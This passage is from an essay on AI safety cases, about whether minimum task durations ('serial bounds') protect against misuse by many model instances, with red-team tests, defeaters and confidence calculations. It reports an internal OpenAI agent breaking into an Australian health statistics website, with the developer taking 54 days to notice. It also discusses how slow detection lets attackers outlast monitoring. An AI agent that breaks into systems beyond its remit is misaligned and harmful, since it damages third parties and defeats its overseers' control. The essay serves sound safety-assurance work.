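But the developer has to know when the attacker's time starts. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025. It puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means that, on average, attackers were using a flaw a week before its maker released a patch.

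Attackers can also complete slow steps in advance, before the deadline applies. In many ransomware attacks, one group breaks in and hands its access to another. The median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, as the first groups increasingly installed the second groups' tools during the break-in. Anyone who treated the eight-hour delay as fixed in 2022 would have been wrong by 2025.

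### Harm that adds up

For harms that add up, such as fraud and extortion, throughput matters more than latency, and a serial bound limits only latency.

An attacker with 1,000 instances can put them all on one task or divide them into teams that each do the whole task. The table shows the results for the 20-month task if every team starts again as soon as it finishes.

| Teams | Instances per team | Months per task | Tasks finished per month |
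|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.02 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.18 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 |

The single large team comes closest to the two-month minimum, but 999 of its instances are idle for nearly all of that time. When the instances work alone, each task takes ten times as long, but together they finish about 100 times as many tasks in the same period.

The results need not arrive in batches either. If 100 teams of ten start at even intervals, the first result arrives after 3.8 months and another follows about every 28 hours. Victims would see an attack almost every day, although each one takes a team at least 3.8 months.

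A shortage of equipment or materials can limit throughput where serial steps do not. If each task occupies a particular type of machine for two months and the attacker has four of them, the attacker can finish at most two tasks a month. A developer worried about harm that adds up across tasks should therefore look for shortages before looking for serial steps.

### Harm that needs one success

Someone who wants to build a weapon may not care whether it takes two months or two years. Delay then helps only if somebody stops the project, the model becomes unavailable while the project still needs it, or people use the time to prepare a defence.

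Suppose investigators have the same chance of finding and stopping the project in every month that it runs. The table shows their overall chance of stopping it for three durations. A thousand instances would finish the task in about 15 hours if it had no serial steps, but with those steps they need two months. One instance working alone needs 20 months.

| Monthly chance of stopping the project | 15 hours | 2 months | 20 months |
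|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 19% | 88% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 78% | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If investigators have a 10 per cent chance of stopping a project each month, the serial steps make them about 90 times as likely to stop it, but four projects in five still succeed. If the monthly chance is 78 per cent, investigators stop 95 per cent of projects. But if ten groups try independently, the chance of stopping all ten is only about 60 per cent.

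### Whether anyone would notice in time

The defenders' response is also a chain of steps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical claim that a developer could take a model offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer shuts the model down within one more. The claim needs a side-claim that each step starts as soon as the previous one ends.

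Seven days fits easily into two months. If the revision and the shutdown take six days, the developer has up to 55 days to notice the attack. One defeater Barrett and colleagues consider is that some past attacks of new types went unnoticed for many weeks.

Mandiant's figures suggest that 55 days is enough time to detect typical break-ins but not careful ones. The median intruder in 2025 went undetected for 14 days. For espionage the median was 122 days, and some intruders using one piece of hidden software stayed for nearly 400. Kutscher notes that organisations often delete their logs after 90 days, so they may never learn how such intruders got in. Mandiant's figures include only intrusions that somebody eventually found. They also count from the moment of entry, so they exclude any time an attacker spends preparing on their own computers, which would give the victim nothing to detect.

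A developer may be slow to notice what its own model does. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics website on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible for the website on day 83, and the agency confirmed the weakness on day 88. The break-in took about an hour, so it did not test a serial bound, but a two-month project started the same day would have finished before OpenAI emailed the agency.

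Stopping a model can be much faster than noticing a problem. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can halt the output of any model on its research systems within 35 seconds of deciding to. The decision may take longer because developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. Goemans and colleagues list this incentive as a defeater. Barrett and colleagues suggest having an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions.

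Even a prompt shutdown may come too late, because an attacker who already has a complete plan from the model can carry on without it. The serial steps that are hardest to speed up, such as growing cells, often don't require a model. Withdrawing the model interrupts the project only if the attacker still needs its help, for example to interpret each round of results.

### Weights that nobody can recall

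Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and share them. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can then take the model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight than one for a model the developer hosts. A two-month bound gives no protection against an attacker who starts on the day of release and goes undetected for two months.

No finite delay is long enough by itself when the model remains available forever and the attacker needs only one success. A longer bound only postpones the earliest possible success. If the minimum were ten years, the attacker would have ten years of new tools to use with the old weights, and might well replace them with a better model.

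The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives those who protect computer systems an advantage that may not last. It urges them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers gain wide access to the same capabilities. A two-month delay prevents an attack permanently if defenders can repair every system exposed to it in six weeks, but if the repairs take a year, most of those systems will still be exposed when the delay ends.

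A developer who relies on this reasoning should therefore state who will build the defence and how long it will take. For some harms, no defence may be coming, in which case a delay only postpones the harm.

### How a developer could write the premise

Developers have begun to treat safety cases as a goal, but not yet as routine practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and argues that a developer should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

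Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, where scope means the conditions under which the argument holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. A serial bound written to this standard might read as follows, with invented figures:

- **Scope.** The developer hosts the model and nobody else has its weights. The case covers groups that run up to 100,000 instances, and it expires after a year.
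- **Harm and deadline.** A group uses the model to make a particular weapon. The developer or the authorities would stop the project within 45 days of its first laboratory step.
- **Main claim.** No such group could finish within 60 days of that step.
- **Serial steps.** The work includes three laboratory steps of at least 20 days each, and each one uses material that the previous one produced.

The limit on instances matters because the size of the group affects whether the serial bound is true. The bound is supposed to hold for any number of instances, but a larger group can try more routes and prepare for more possible results. The limit of 100,000 is ten times the size of the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

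The 45 days and the 60 days also have to start from the same event. If the time in the main claim started at the first laboratory step but the response time started at the first suspicious purchase, the two numbers would not be comparable. Barrett and colleagues include this kind of error, in which a term changes meaning partway through an argument, in a checklist of defeaters.

The case then needs a side-claim for each of the argument's five premises. The table pairs each one with possible evidence and a defeater.

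| How the bound could fail | Side-claim | Possible evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group reorganises the task | The three steps cannot overlap | Each step uses up the previous step's product | The group obtains those products elsewhere and starts all three steps at once |
| The developer has misidentified the serial steps | All three steps are necessary and indivisible | Outside specialists drew the same task graph | They all relied on the same published method |
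| The developer has misjudged how long a step takes | No step can take less than 20 days | The fastest times on record | The records come from laboratories that were not in a hurry |
| The group tries many routes at once | Every other route also takes at least 60 days | A red team searched for faster ones | The red team ignored routes with a small chance of success |
| The bound only delays the harm | Someone would stop the project within 45 days | Unannounced drills | Real projects have gone unnoticed for longer |

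The fourth side-claim is weaker than the premise that only one route exists, and so easier to defend. It allows for other routes as long as all of them are slow.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a demonstration of a 30-day route. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that the recorded times include safety checks an attacker would skip. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion does not follow even if the evidence is sound. For example, the steps might take 60 days, but nobody would discover the project for a year.

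In Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues use, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every broader claim that depends on it. The developer must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining doubt as a risk.

The same checklist warns against circular arguments, and a serial bound can easily become one. A developer who bases the task graph on how people do the work has already assumed that AI systems would not find another way to do it.

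### Tests that could break the premise

The most direct test is to pay a red team to redesign the task. The team would have the model, the best available software for running groups of agents, and a reward for each day it cuts from the minimum time. It could look for steps that could overlap, other routes, faster equipment and ways to avoid detection.

A red team's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, unless the team probably would have found one if it did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point about safety cases in general, where a developer has to argue that the red team is capable and well motivated.

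A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer starts with 50 per cent confidence in the bound, and a red team would find a shortcut with probability q if there were one. If the team fails, confidence in the bound rises to

1 / (1 + (1 − q))

For q = 0.2 this is 56 per cent, so the developer learns almost nothing from a weak team's failure. For q = 0.9 it is 91 per cent. If a second team that is equally good and independent also fails, confidence rises to 99 per cent. If the second team would miss the same shortcuts as the first, confidence stays at 91 per cent. Two teams with different training and methods therefore provide stronger evidence than two similar ones.

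The developer could estimate q by giving the red team other tasks that have known shortcuts, without revealing the shortcuts. MinRoot would have been a good example before the attack on it became widely known. If the team finds only two of ten such shortcuts, its failure to find one in the real task should not give anyone much confidence in a bound.

Outsiders may be better than colleagues at criticising a safety case. Barrett and colleagues describe an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend several rounds of criticism, first from within the team that writes the safety case, then from specialists elsewhere in the company and finally from third parties.

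Another test would use a harmless project with a similar task graph. The developer would publish a minimum time for the project, then let large teams of agents try to beat it by any means. If a team succeeded, this would show that the developer's method of drawing task graphs is unreliable, whatever the cause of the error. If every team failed, this would support the method but not prove the bound for the dangerous task.

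Drills could test the 45-day response. A trusted group would begin a harmless imitation of the project without warning, and the developer would record how long its staff took to notice and act.

All these results would go out of date. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements from better scaffolding and prompting, and for some further training. Once the model's improvements use up this allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. A serial bound needs a similar rule that also covers changes in laboratory equipment and published methods.

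The gap between 60 days and 45 limits how long the case can hold. If new equipment cut the time for every step by 25 per cent, the minimum would fall to 45 days and the margin would disappear. If step times fell steadily by 10 per cent a year, this would take about two years and nine months. The developer should also expect sudden jumps. LCS35 lasted about 20 years instead of the intended 35 because squaring sped up much more than Rivest had predicted. A new model, a new way of organising agents or a published shortcut should therefore end the case early.

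### Confidence in five side-claims at once

The bound needs all five side-claims to be true. If they are independent and the developer is 90 per cent confident in each, the confidence in all five together is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A developer who finds every part of the argument convincing should therefore be only 59 per cent confident in the whole.

Side-claims are seldom independent. The same specialists might supply evidence for several of them and be wrong about them all. If the side-claims always failed together, the combined confidence would be 90 per cent. If no two ever failed together, the five 10 per cent chances of failure would add up, and the combined confidence would be 50 per cent. Without knowing how the side-claims are related, the developer can say only that the combined confidence is between 50 and 90 per cent.

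To have 95 per cent confidence in the whole argument, the developer would need about 99 per cent in each side-claim. Barrett and colleagues found the same difficulty in their seven-day shutdown example, which has seven parts and would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. Their illustrative values, which are invented and range from 60 to 90 per cent, give only 17 per cent overall. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent for claims about future attackers, and the example is only a fragment of a full safety case.

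These calculations also penalise careful developers, because writing down more assumptions lowers the score. A developer who left out the side-claim about other routes would report 66 per cent instead of 59, although the argument would be worse.

Many specialists distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues agree with Assurance 2.0 that the figures are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as absolute probabilities.

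Comparing confidence in each side-claim can show where more work would help most. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent confident in four side-claims but only 60 per cent confident in a fifth, that every other route is slow. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of 49 per cent. Raising the four strong side-claims to 99 per cent increases it to 58 per cent, whereas raising the weak one to 80 per cent increases it to 65 per cent. The claim about other routes is likely to be the weakest in practice too, because a red team can never search every route.

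Barrett and colleagues also tried using a panel of language models in place of human experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

### One layer among several

A defender of serial bounds could reply that 59 per cent is respectable for one part of a safety case, though it would be poor for the whole. The figure is the chance that all the side-claims are true, so the remaining 41 per cent is the chance that at least one is false, not the chance of a catastrophe. Even if one is false, the model may be too weak for the task, the attacker may make mistakes, or other safeguards may work.

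Developers already combine safeguards in this way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes "defense in depth", with isolated computing environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for a claim could raise confidence in it. Suppose a developer is 80 per cent confident in a separate argument that the model cannot carry out one essential step, however many instances run. If this argument is independent of the serial-bound argument, which has a 0.41 chance of being unsound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.41, or about 92 per cent. The gain is smaller if both depend on the same red team's list of strategies.

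A bound can also make monitoring much more effective. In the earlier example, where investigators had a 50 per cent chance each month of stopping a project, the serial steps raised the share of projects they would stop from 1.4 to 75 per cent. If the developer had overestimated the minimum time, and it was one month instead of two, investigators would still stop half of the projects.

A developer might relax other safeguards because of the bound. Buhl and colleagues note that critics have long accused safety cases of giving false assurance, and a precise-looking minimum time could add to it. For harm that needs only one success, the bound and the monitoring also depend on each other. If nobody is watching, the attacker waits out the two months, so a developer who treats the bound and the monitoring as independent layers has counted the monitoring twice.
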